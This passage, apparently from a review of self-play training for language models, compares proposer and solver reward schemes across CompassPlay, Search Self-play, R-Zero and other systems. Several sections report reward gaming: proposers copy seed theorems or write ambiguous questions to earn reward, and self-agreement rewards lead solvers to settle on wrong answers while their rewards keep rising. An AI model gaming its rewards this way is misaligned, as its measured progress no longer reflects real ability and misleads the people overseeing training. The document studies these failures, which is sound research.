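Training the proposer with SOAR seems mainly to have made a good set of problems more likely. On MATH and HARP, problems from the untrained proposer sometimes worked about as well as SOAR's, but less reliably. On OlympiadBench the results largely overlapped. The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems itself, so it had learned to write problems that helped the solver with them without becoming a better solver. This was possible because the proposer and solver have separate weights.

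All this takes a lot of computing. A single run for a three-billion-parameter model used 32 high-end GPUs for two days or more.

### CompassPlay: estimate the gain from a gradient

*CompassPlay* avoids these training runs by estimating how much a problem would help the solver. It uses gradients, which describe how a loss changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly. The loss here is lower when the solver is more likely to write a given correct solution.

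Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on a proposed problem x, and let η be the size of a small training step. The step changes the weights from θ to θ − η · g(x). If L is the average loss on some reference problems, the benefit of the step is

U(x) = L(θ) − L(θ − η · g(x)) ≈ η · ⟨g(x), g_ref⟩

where g_ref is the gradient of L. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The approximation treats the loss as a straight slope near the current weights, which is reasonable for a very small step. A problem should therefore help if its gradient points in a similar direction to the reference gradient.

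A problem can also get a large inner product just because its own gradient is large. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, and the proposer earns

r(x) = cos(g(x), g_ref) = ⟨g(x), g_ref⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖g_ref‖)

This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

The earlier loop and ambiguous function can serve as an example. The solver got each one right in two of eight rollouts. Suppose the model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5. The gradients for the two problems are invented.

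| | Loop | Ambiguous function |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's reward | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (24, −18) |
| Length of gradient | 5 | 30 |
| Inner product with (4, 3) | 24 | 42 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.28 |

With η = 0.01, the estimated fall in the reference loss is 0.24 for the loop and 0.42 for the ambiguous function. The ambiguous function scores higher by this measure only because it changes the weights six times as much, mostly in a direction that does not help with the reference problems. If both steps had a length of 0.05, the loop would lower the loss by 0.24 and the ambiguous function by only 0.07. The cosine measures the benefit for a given amount of change to the model. In a comparison with one run of each, using the cosine instead of the inner product improved the final results by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics.

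A real ambiguous problem wouldn't necessarily have a low cosine, because the gradient comes from the intended solution, and learning to write that solution could still help with the reference problems. CompassPlay can distinguish between problems with equal solve rates, but it doesn't check whether a problem has a single right answer.

The coding experiments keep Absolute Zero's tasks and shared weights and change only the proposer's reward. The reference set is 32 MATH problems with known solutions, which the proposer never sees and the solver never trains on. CompassPlay recalculates their gradient as the solver changes, so the direction it rewards changes too. Only problems with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 can earn the cosine reward. This still excludes blind spots such as −7 // 2, even though the executor supplies the correct answer and CompassPlay could calculate a gradient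 from it.

Over the last quarter of training, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on three coding benchmarks and 50.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than with Absolute Zero's reward. It was ahead on all eight benchmarks, with three runs of each method. We calculate from the published spread between runs that the coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error and the mathematics gain only about 1.5 times, so the coding gain is more secure. A single run that rewarded only the solver reached 48.0% in mathematics.

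Calculating the gradients makes each step about a third slower. After 69 GPU-hours, close to the full length of an Absolute Zero run, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. CompassPlay also uses a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which Absolute Zero lacks. This could explain the gain in mathematics, but it's less obvious why it should also improve coding.

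The mathematical argument doesn't fully justify the method, because it describes a step that makes a known solution more likely, while the solver trains by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. When the experimenters used gradients of the reinforcement learning objective for both the problem and the reference, accuracy was lower for the same amount of compute. The benchmark results are therefore stronger evidence for the cosine than the derivation is.

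*CompassPlay* also reimplements SOAR, in a run that took 109 GPU-hours and produced a model less accurate than the untrained one. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because it was a single run of 20 steps that departed from the original method in five ways. SOAR's reward can be coarse, though. At each step of this run, 256 problems shared two to four distinct reward values, while CompassPlay gives each eligible problem its own.

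Both methods reward only short-term improvement, over ten training steps in SOAR and one very small step in CompassPlay. In the tutoring study, training the tutor for the gain from one conversation made it ask for justification more than twice as often, but it also stopped assigning independent work, whose benefit would come after the conversation. A proposer rewarded for immediate improvement might likewise neglect good problems whose benefit comes later, though neither self-play study tested for this.

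### Copying the reference problem

The proposer couldn't see the reference problems in the coding experiments, but it could in a second set of experiments, which used the proof language Lean. The proposer and solver were separate copies of one model. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new theorem based on it. CompassPlay used the seed as the reference, comparing the gradient for the new theorem's proof with the gradient for the seed's proof.

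The theorem whose gradient best matches the seed's is the seed itself. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds, sharing more than 80% of their distinct tokens. With a reward based only on difficulty, the figure was below 1% by iteration 40. Many of the copies differed from their seeds only in the names of theorems and variables. When the experimenters standardised these names at iteration 39, 77.5% of the new theorems were identical to their seeds.

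This is like telling a student the answer. Practice on a renamed theorem makes the solver more likely to reproduce a proof it has already found, which is what the reward measures, but adds little to what it can prove. Sundaram and colleagues similarly found in early trials of SOAR that proposers given example questions often copied them. The proposer in Bailey and colleagues' Lean system also saw a target theorem, but the solver had never proved it, so an exact copy would usually have had a solve rate of zero and earned nothing.

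To discourage copying, CompassPlay multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

r(x) = cos(g(x), g_ref) · (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct tokens shared by the new theorem and its seed, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.98 and J = 0.9 would earn about 0.10, while a theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.4 would earn 0.30.

With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150. The measure compares the original text, so it can miss some similarity when names have been changed. At iteration 40, it classed 1.5% of theorems as near-copies, while the check with standardised names classed 4.5% as near-copies, even with a stricter threshold of 90%.

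The two parts of the reward worked better together than separately. Compared with the difficulty reward, the solver proved on average 13.6 more target theorems with both parts, 3.1 more with the cosine alone and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone, so being different from the seed was not enough to make a theorem useful. These differences are small and come from single runs. At iteration 150, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets with the full method and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The saving in compute was larger, with the full method needing 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach the difficulty reward's final total.

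### Search Self-play: a check that needs both roles

SOAR and CompassPlay reward the proposer directly for helping the solver. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a competitive reward and makes the proposer show that its question is fair. The proposer and solver share weights, and the model answers questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia pages. The proposer receives an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", searches for facts connected with it and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then makes five attempts to find the answer with its own searches.

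The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate, even for questions that the solver never answers, so on its own the reward would favour false or meaningless questions. To prevent this, a model must first answer each question using only the pages that the proposer found, without searching. If it fails, the question is left out of training. The proposer therefore has to cooperate with the solver before competing with it, by supplying evidence that the solver can use to answer the question.

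Simple rules first remove empty or very short questions, questions that contain the answer, and questions written without any search. The check on the evidence then blocks questions whose supposed answer doesn't follow from what the proposer found. But a question can pass this check and still have no clear answer in the wider collection. For example, a proposer that has found five biographies can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer only among those five people. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing in unrelated pages from other questions, which might include someone born earlier.

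A harder case was the question "Temptations singer", whose expected answer was Otis Williams. The proposer's pages featured Williams, so the question could pass the check. A solver searching freely found several singers from the group and answered David Ruffin in one attempt and Williams in another. The question was ambiguous, but its partial solve rate made it look suitably difficult. Random extra pages would rarely mention another member of the same group, so they probably offer less protection against this kind of ambiguity.

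Lu and colleagues tested the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks of general questions and four of questions that require several steps. We calculated the first row by averaging the published scores.

| Version | General questions | Questions with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
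| Check with the proposer's pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 4 unrelated pages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated pages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, self-play hardly improved the model. With too many unrelated pages, the check became unreliable and the gain on the harder questions disappeared. By default, however, a separate 32-billion-parameter model did the checking, to make sampling more efficient. The results therefore show that checking the evidence helps, but not that a seven-billion-parameter model can reliably check its own questions.

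Training the proposer with this reward also helped. When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver and kept the proposer fixed, the solver's success on the proposer's questions rose to about 90%, higher than when they trained both. However, its accuracy on two held-out benchmarks rose at first and then fell, and its final average across all seven benchmarks was 44.2%, compared with 49.5% for the solver trained alongside the proposer.

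A seemingly small change to the reward had a much worse effect. In the main experiments, the proposer received no reward for an invalid question. When Lu and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.1 instead, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising because the system filled its training batches with old questions that the solver had seen many times, so training would have looked successful from that reward alone.

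The cause seems to be how the penalty combined with the training algorithm. Each update multiplied the proposer's reward by the change that would make its text more likely, without first subtracting an average reward. A reward of zero therefore left the model unchanged, while a negative reward made the invalid question less likely without showing the model what a valid one looked like. Probability moved to other text, much of it also invalid, and the proposer's output became steadily more random. Absolute Zero also penalises invalid proposals, but it subtracts an average, so the valid proposals in a mixed batch have above-average rewards and become more likely.

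## When both roles settle on problems they agree about

In one Search Self-play run, the solver's reward kept rising on old questions while the proposer had almost stopped writing valid new ones. Rewards measure progress even less reliably when the solver is rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proposer and solver can then both keep receiving rewards while accuracy on outside problems stalls or falls.

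### How agreement can reward a wrong answer

Suppose a solver tries 16 times to evaluate −7 // 2 in Python. It answers −3 ten times and −4, the right answer, six times. Under one form of self-agreement reward, each answer earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave it.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.77 |
| −4 (right) | 6 | 0.375 | −1.29 |

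Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely. If this continues until all 16 attempts give −3, the average reward rises from 0.53 to 1 while accuracy falls from 0.375 to 0. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward no longer changes the solver. If −4 had started with ten attempts and −3 with six, the same process would have taught the right answer. Rewarding self-agreement makes the most common answer more likely, so it helps only if that answer is usually right.

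SQLM's proposer does nothing to correct the mistake. It earns its reward while the answers are split, so it has to move on to another problem once they agree, even on a wrong answer.

### Seven versions of one loop

Pu, Weng and colleagues tested this kind of failure in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to both write and solve problems, with a different prompt for each role. In the main task, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The second task has the same structure but uses a toy language that the model can't have seen before, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A typical expression might be the larger of x + 3 and 2y, and every expression evaluates to a single whole number.

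The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate, estimated from eight attempts. To calculate the solve rate, Pu and colleagues used the executor's output as the right answer in some runs and the output the proposer had claimed in others. The solver earned its reward either for matching the executor or for agreeing with its other attempts, as in the example above. With the data gate on, a Python program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, any response in a readable format could enter.

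They ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The table gives the accuracy of each trained model on test problems.

| Right answer for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Executor's | Correctness | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor's | Self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's own | Self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
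| Executor's | Correctness | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's own | Correctness | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Executor's | Self-agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's own | Self-agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. Every model trained with it reached at least 0.67, and every model trained without it fell below 0.01. The same split appeared on tests of predicting inputs and writing code. With the gate, the model learned even when neither reward used the executor's answers.

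To see what went wrong without the gate, Pu and colleagues tracked the solver's self-agreement reward minus its true accuracy. In both Python runs that used self-agreement without the gate, this gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver was earning nearly the full reward for agreeing with itself while its answers were almost always wrong.

Rewarding the solver for correct answers didn't keep the Python runs from failing, because some programs had no stable answer. For instance, a program that turns a set of words into a list may return them in a different order on each run. The executor records one order, and the solver can only guess which. The proposer also wrote programs whose output depended on side effects or on how the computer displayed decimals. As these programs took up more of the pool, the solver learned less from the executor's verdicts.

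The toy language has no such ambiguity. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed close to their starting accuracy, but those rewarded for self-agreement still got worse, so a model can settle on wrong answers even without ambiguous programs. The improvements with the gate in the toy language are less certain, because each score comes from 150 expressions and, by our calculation, the gains are only one to two standard errors.

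Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more for stability than the choice of reward. But their gate works by running the programs, so it is a source of outside information, and SQLM has nothing similar for arithmetic or algebra. The gate also lets through some problems on which the solver's answers might agree but be wrong. For example, −7 // 2 would pass because it runs without error and always gives −4. In a later set of runs with the gate on and both rewards based on the model's own answers, self-agreement still exceeded accuracy by 0.16 late in training. The gate seems to have worked because the solver's most common answer to programs that passed was right often enough.

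### When the proposer's reward uses the right answers

In Python without the gate, the solver reached false agreement in fewer steps when the executor supplied the answers for the proposer's reward than when the proposer supplied them itself, though both runs ended near zero. We might expect a reward that depends on true answers to slow the slide into false agreement, and Pu and colleagues call this result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to true answers writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver's attempts converge most easily on these.

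This can't be the whole explanation, since the gate admits only well-behaved programs and the same pair of rewards was stable with the gate on. The reward formula may be another cause. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, its true solve rate is zero, so the proposer earns 1, and the solver also earns 1 for perfect agreement. Both roles therefore get the highest possible reward on a problem that trains the model to be wrong.

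When the proposer supplies the answer itself, it earns that reward only if its answer differs from the solver's. Two roles that share weights may well make the same mistake, and then the proposer earns nothing. Absolute Zero's reward would also give the proposer nothing here, because it is zero whenever the solver always fails. Pu and colleagues didn't try that version. The incentive to write such problems was also present in the stable runs with the gate, so at most it explains why the collapse was faster, not why it happened.

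The toy-language results don't support a general rule either. The model whose proposer reward used the executor's answers ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the model whose proposer supplied its own answers.

### How many bad programs it takes

Pu and colleagues next let programs that failed the gate's checks enter the pool with probability ε, which they set at seven values from 0 to 1. Both rewards in these runs depended only on the model's own answers. The share of bad programs in the pool depends on both ε and how many bad programs the proposer writes.

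A small leak had a large effect on training but hardly any on test accuracy. At ε = 0.05, the gap between self-agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the main Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but by ε = 0.40 it had fallen to 0.004. On a broader test that mixed in easier and less closely related problems, accuracy at ε = 0.40 was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so anyone watching only that test could have missed the collapse.

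Theory for fixed sets of problems predicts that learning reverses only when a checker accepts bad items more readily than good ones. This gate accepted good programs more readily than bad ones unless ε was 1, yet training failed at much lower values. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since bad programs in the pool also influence what the proposer writes next.

They also tested whether a model could tolerate a leak once it had learned the task. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. The model was about as accurate as a strictly gated one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strictly gated model. At step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, in which the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Either a late leak is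 worse than an early one or single runs vary a lot.

A strict gate also didn't keep the model improving indefinitely. When both rewards used the executor's answers, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. Late in the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were suitable for the pool. Pu and colleagues found that the model stopped improving because there were too few problems of suitable difficulty. Letting in bad programs didn't help, and they suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead.

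### Labels that get worse as problems get harder

Mathematics in words has no executor to run, so self-play systems often use a vote to label the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured how the accuracy of these labels changed during training. Their proposer and solver are separate models that start as copies of the same base model. The solver answers each question ten times. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

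r = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. A question is therefore worth most when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match, with the most common answer as the label.

Huang and colleagues alternated between training the proposer for five steps and the solver for fifteen. They had GPT-4o answer 200 of the proposer's questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. They used Gemini in a second analysis. The table shows the results for a four-billion-parameter model and its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

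| Solver training steps | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 42.6 |
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 60 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges give different accuracy levels, but both show a clear decline. Some decline is expected because the questions became harder. Graded against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from step 15 got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. The proposer's reward also makes the labels less reliable, because it favours questions that divide the solver's answers, where a vote is most likely to be wrong.

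Other systems show a similar decline. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35% by the fifth round of training. The system's own labelling method also became less accurate, though it remained much more accurate than the vote. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites VisPlay, a system for images, whose estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Heakl, Choi and colleagues also asked people to check labels for questions about images, and found that 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong, compared with 18% of labels from a judging model. In one of their illustrations, the model counted two mugs in three of five attempts at a picture that contains one, so training rewards the wrong count.

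But wrong labels don't fully explain when R-Zero stops improving. The four-billion-parameter model kept improving until more than half of its labels were wrong, by Gemini's count, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still right. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt that label errors are the main cause, and suggest that training only on a model's own output may also make that output less varied or amplify the model's biases. The larger model's decline was mild compared with the collapse in Python, and at step 60 it still scored four points higher than before training.

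A solver may learn something even from a question with the wrong label. *RISE* (2026), another study of questions about images, attributes this partly to the practice the question gives in looking closely and reasoning. Moderate errors were tolerable in that study, but the later stages of training became unstable when the experimenters removed a component that checked question quality. Sundaram and colleagues' solver likewise improved after training on problems whose answers were mostly wrong. But their proposer was rewarded only if the solver got better at real problems, whereas R-Zero's proposer can keep receiving rewards after such improvement stops.

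Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found evidence of the loss of variety in a rerun of R-Zero. Their measure of the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. The questions also grew harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions evidently didn't prevent the loss of variety, though removing the penalty lowered the final mathematics score by about three points in the original study.

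### A proposer chasing a moving target

Even with perfect labels, a proposer that aims for a success rate of one half has a difficulty, because the solver changes as it learns. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, illustrate this with a toy model. If the solver has ability φ and a question has difficulty τ, the probability of a right answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(φ − τ)))

and the proposer tries to minimise |p − 0.5|. The ideal question has a difficulty equal to the solver's ability.

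Suppose the solver's ability φ is 0 and the proposer is writing questions of difficulty 0.5. The solver gets 38% of them right, so they are slightly too hard, and the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.4. Meanwhile the solver trains and its ability rises to 1. It now gets 65% of the new questions right and would have got 62% of the old ones right, so the proposer should have made the questions harder instead.

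Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability and the proposer takes a small enough step. If the difficulty had been 2, making the questions easier would still have been the right change after the solver improved. The problem arises because the proposer lags behind the solver, so it matters less if the solver changes little between the proposer's updates. R-Zero trains its solver for 15 steps at a time, while Absolute Zero updates both roles at every step. The proof doesn't show that the solver stops learning, since it can still learn from questions it gets right 65% of the time.

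Fan and colleagues looked for such instability in practice by rerunning R-Zero and testing each round's solver on each round's questions. They treated a stronger model's answers as correct. The third proposer's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. This back-and-forth fits the toy model, but one sequence of five proposers could also fluctuate for other reasons.

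DARC avoids the moving target by training the roles in two stages. The proposer first learns to write questions from a document at a requested level of difficulty. Its reward is

r = 1 − |s − t|

where t is the requested success rate and s is the rate achieved by a fixed solver. A question that a judging model finds unconnected to the document costs the proposer 1. In the second stage, the proposer no longer changes. It writes a collection of questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard.

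The labels come from a copy of the solver that can read the document. The copy answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label unless too few answers agree. The solver sees only the question. If the copy finds the answer in the document, it can correct a mistake the solver makes every time it answers from memory.

Across three base models and nine benchmarks, DARC raised average scores by 10.9 points. It beat Fan and colleagues' rerun of SPICE, which used the same documents, so access to documents doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the two systems also label answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training in stages. The training is stable, but once the proposer stops learning, it can't adjust its problems to weaknesses that appear or remain as the solver trains.

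### Drift towards easy problems

The simplest way the two roles could settle is for the proposer to write problems that the solver can already do. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The clearest case is in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a student project by Allen and Stäblein for a Stanford course. They trained two copies of a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 26, 4 and 2 can make 44 as (26 − 4) × 2.

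In one run, the proposer earned a reward if the solver succeeded in 5% to 75% of its attempts. Allen and Stäblein used a high learning rate for the proposer and a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. The problems became easier until the solver almost always succeeded. Its results on 50 outside puzzles were then very uneven. It failed 19 of them in all 16 attempts and solved another 19 in at least 12.

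By the end, however, the proposer was earning no reward, so the two roles hadn't found problems that rewarded them both. The proposer had overshot into a region where every problem earned it zero, which gave it no information about how to get back. This looks more like unstable training than a shared preference for easy problems. Checking the proposer's reward would have revealed the failure, which would have been easy to miss from the solver's excellent reward alone.

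A more cautious run failed in the opposite direction. The proposer mostly wrote puzzles with no solution, and the solver succeeded on the solvable ones only 17% of the time, against a target of 40%. A programming error also left the proposer without reward on 71% of steps. After Allen and Stäblein fixed the error, the puzzles reached the target difficulty, but the best solver from that run was right on only 45.5% of its attempts at outside puzzles, compared with 54.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of puzzles. The project used a single run of each version and a very small model, so it shows that both kinds of drift can happen but not how common they are.

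### Giving the loop information from outside

If both roles start with the same mistaken belief, more practice on their own questions is unlikely to correct it. Liu and colleagues also argue that when the proposer and solver know the same things, the proposer can't genuinely challenge the solver, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. SPICE's documents, which only the proposer sees, help with both problems.

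SPICE used 20,000 documents and improved the average scores of four base models by 5.7 to 11.9 points. But it treats any question in the right format as valid, and does not separately check that the proposer has read the answer correctly.

Yu and colleagues instead add a few examples from outside the loop. Their system, R-Few, draws on 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer receives zero to five of these examples before writing each question. The solver trains on both the examples and the proposer's questions, using only those of medium difficulty. The examples show the proposer what a reasonable question looks like and give the solver some answers that don't depend on its own vote.

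The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. Yu and colleagues took the SPICE results from Liu and colleagues' paper, so small differences between the two systems mean little.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
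| General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which uses no outside answers, already produced most of the improvement over the base model. The extra information added one to three points. Its effect on the questions may matter more for longer training, since R-Few's questions kept a steady length and variety while R-Zero's did not.

For images, Heakl and colleagues replaced the vote with a calculation. Their model turns a picture into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. A fixed program uses the record to write a question and compute the answer, and the model checks each fact the program used. People judged 94% of the answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting. The smallest model gained 3.18 points on average, against 1.01 for the best competing method, and its gain grew to 3.84 over three rounds. The model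 can still misread the picture, but checking whether one mug is blue is easier than checking a whole answer. The fixed programs also limit which questions the system can ask.

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no single right answer to extract or compute, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score the solver's responses. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is low, and the solver gets a higher reward when its own score is high. The proposer, solver and judge are separate models. The judge is an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, and it trains alongside the other two.

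If the judge learned from its own scores, it could reinforce its own errors. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of responses in which they expect one to be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the preferred answer comes from the solver and the other from the proposer, which hasn't been trained to answer. In the rest, the models built the preferred answer from smaller subtasks, and the solver wrote the other in a single attempt.

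To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses. Claude preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the answer built from subtasks only 21% of the time in the first round, so at first the judge was learning from many pairs that labelled the worse answer as better. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, as the solver got better at the subtasks.

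J-Zero's four-billion-parameter model improved through ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. On tasks with checkable answers, J-Zero averaged 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero and 52.7 for a version of J-Zero whose judge didn't change. On open-ended tasks, J-Zero scored 20.8, R-Zero 12.7 and the fixed-judge version 16.4. The fixed-judge version kept up for three rounds before levelling off, which supports training the judge. But much of the lead over R-Zero came from having this judge at all, including what it had learned in its earlier training.

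The comparison between the solver's answers and the proposer's also wouldn't carry over to a model with shared weights. Both roles answer under the same prompt, so their answers would be samples from the same model, and neither role's answers would be better on average. The judge would have to rely on the subtask comparisons, which were mostly wrong in the early rounds.

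## What changes when the proposer is trained and when the weights are shared

Absolute Zero and SQLM both reward the proposer for its problems and use the same weights for the proposer and solver. Either choice could help or harm the solver, and a system's overall gain doesn't show which one mattered.

To find out what rewarding the proposer adds, researchers can compare training that rewards both roles with training that rewards only the solver. When only the solver is rewarded, a proposer with its own weights is frozen and keeps writing the same kinds of problem, but one that shares the solver's weights still changes, because every update for the solver alters it too. Rewarding a proposer that shares weights changes the problems and also gives the network that solves them practice at writing programs or questions.

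### Rewarding only the solver when the weights are shared

Chen and colleagues varied how often SQLM updates its proposer, and in one version never updated it. *CompassPlay* includes a run of Absolute Zero's loop without the proposer's reward. Jiang and colleagues made the same change to OPT-Zero, their system for optimisation problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations where the researchers trained three models. We calculated the last column by dividing the gain from rewarding only the solver by the gain from rewarding both roles.

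| System and test | Before self-play | Only the solver rewarded | Both roles rewarded | Share of the gain without proposer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLM, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 ± 2.5 | 94.8 ± 0.9 | 91% |
| SQLM, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 ± 2.3 | 60.0 ± 1.0 | 77% |
| SQLM, Codeforces | 32.0 | 34.3 ± 2.2 | 39.1 ± 1.9 | 32% |
| Absolute Zero, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 82% |
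| Absolute Zero, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 104% |
| OPT-Zero, six optimisation tests | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 74% |

In SQLM, the difference in multiplication is smaller than its standard error. By our calculation, the differences in linear equations and programming are 2.6 and 2.9 standard errors. That is suggestive for three runs each, but the differences amount to about four equations and six programming problems. The SQLM figures for both roles also come from the update interval that did best overall on these same tests.

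Chen and colleagues' other schedules make the benefit look less certain. When they updated the proposer every ten steps instead of every five, the model scored 95.1% on multiplication, 54.6% on linear equations and 32.4% on Codeforces. The last two scores are lower than those of the version that never updated the proposer. If the benefit came from rewarding the proposer, we would expect updating it every ten steps to work better than never updating it.

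Chen and colleagues also had the model write all 6,400 arithmetic problems before training began, 16 at a time, and asked for a wide range of difficulty. These problems were less varied than those written during training, and the model learned less from them. The researchers suggest that a model responds better to a reward that tracks the solver's ability than to an instruction to be diverse. However, training without any reward for the proposer worked nearly as well for multiplication as training with one, so the missing reward is unlikely to be the main cause. Writing 16 problems in one response may have made them more alike.

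*CompassPlay* compares one solver-only run with three runs of Absolute Zero's full reward. The solver-only run scored 1.9 points lower in coding and 0.3 points higher in mathematics. Within mathematics, it scored 5.4 points higher on MATH500 but 6.2 points lower on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. With so few runs, the coding difference could be chance. Still, the solver-only model gained more than seven points in mathematics, so most or all of Absolute Zero's gain there doesn't seem to need a rewarded proposer. It also trained on only about a third as much text.

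OPT-Zero shows the largest benefit. When Jiang and colleagues also rewarded the proposer, accuracy across all 1,492 test problems rose from 84.3% to 90.3%, or about 90 more problems solved. The choice of test problems can't explain a gain that large, but another training run might give a different figure.

The benefit of training the proposer in OPT-Zero also depended on the reward. The full proposer reward combines the score for a problem's structure with credit for a valid problem and for code that solves it. A simpler reward of 1 or 0 for correctness raised the average only to 76.7%, from 75.1% without proposer rewards. Jiang and colleagues also tried training the proposer to prefer problems with solve rates between 25% and 75%. By our calculation, that version averaged just under 70%, worse than leaving the proposer untrained. It also used a different training algorithm, which learns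 from pairs of better and worse examples, so the target solve rate may not be the cause of the drop.

### Freezing a proposer with its own weights

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, tested a frozen proposer on six base models. In their system, PasoDoble, the proposer and solver start from the same model but have separate weights. The proposer reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver makes six attempts and earns 1 for each answer that matches the proposer's. If s is the solve rate and d is the share of the last 100 questions that the new one doesn't closely resemble, the proposer earns

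r = 1.1 − s + 0.2d if s > 0.2 and d ≥ 0.3, and r = 0 otherwise

With six attempts, a question therefore needs at least two matching answers to earn anything. This threshold is meant to discourage questions with wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared the proposer's answers with GPT-5 mini's, the two agreed on 73% of the questions that met the threshold but that the solver didn't get right every time, and on only 31% of the questions below it.

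Before self-play, both models train briefly on worked examples to learn the required format. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after this warm-up and after self-play.

| Base model | After warm-up | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer | Difference from training the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 | +1.1 |
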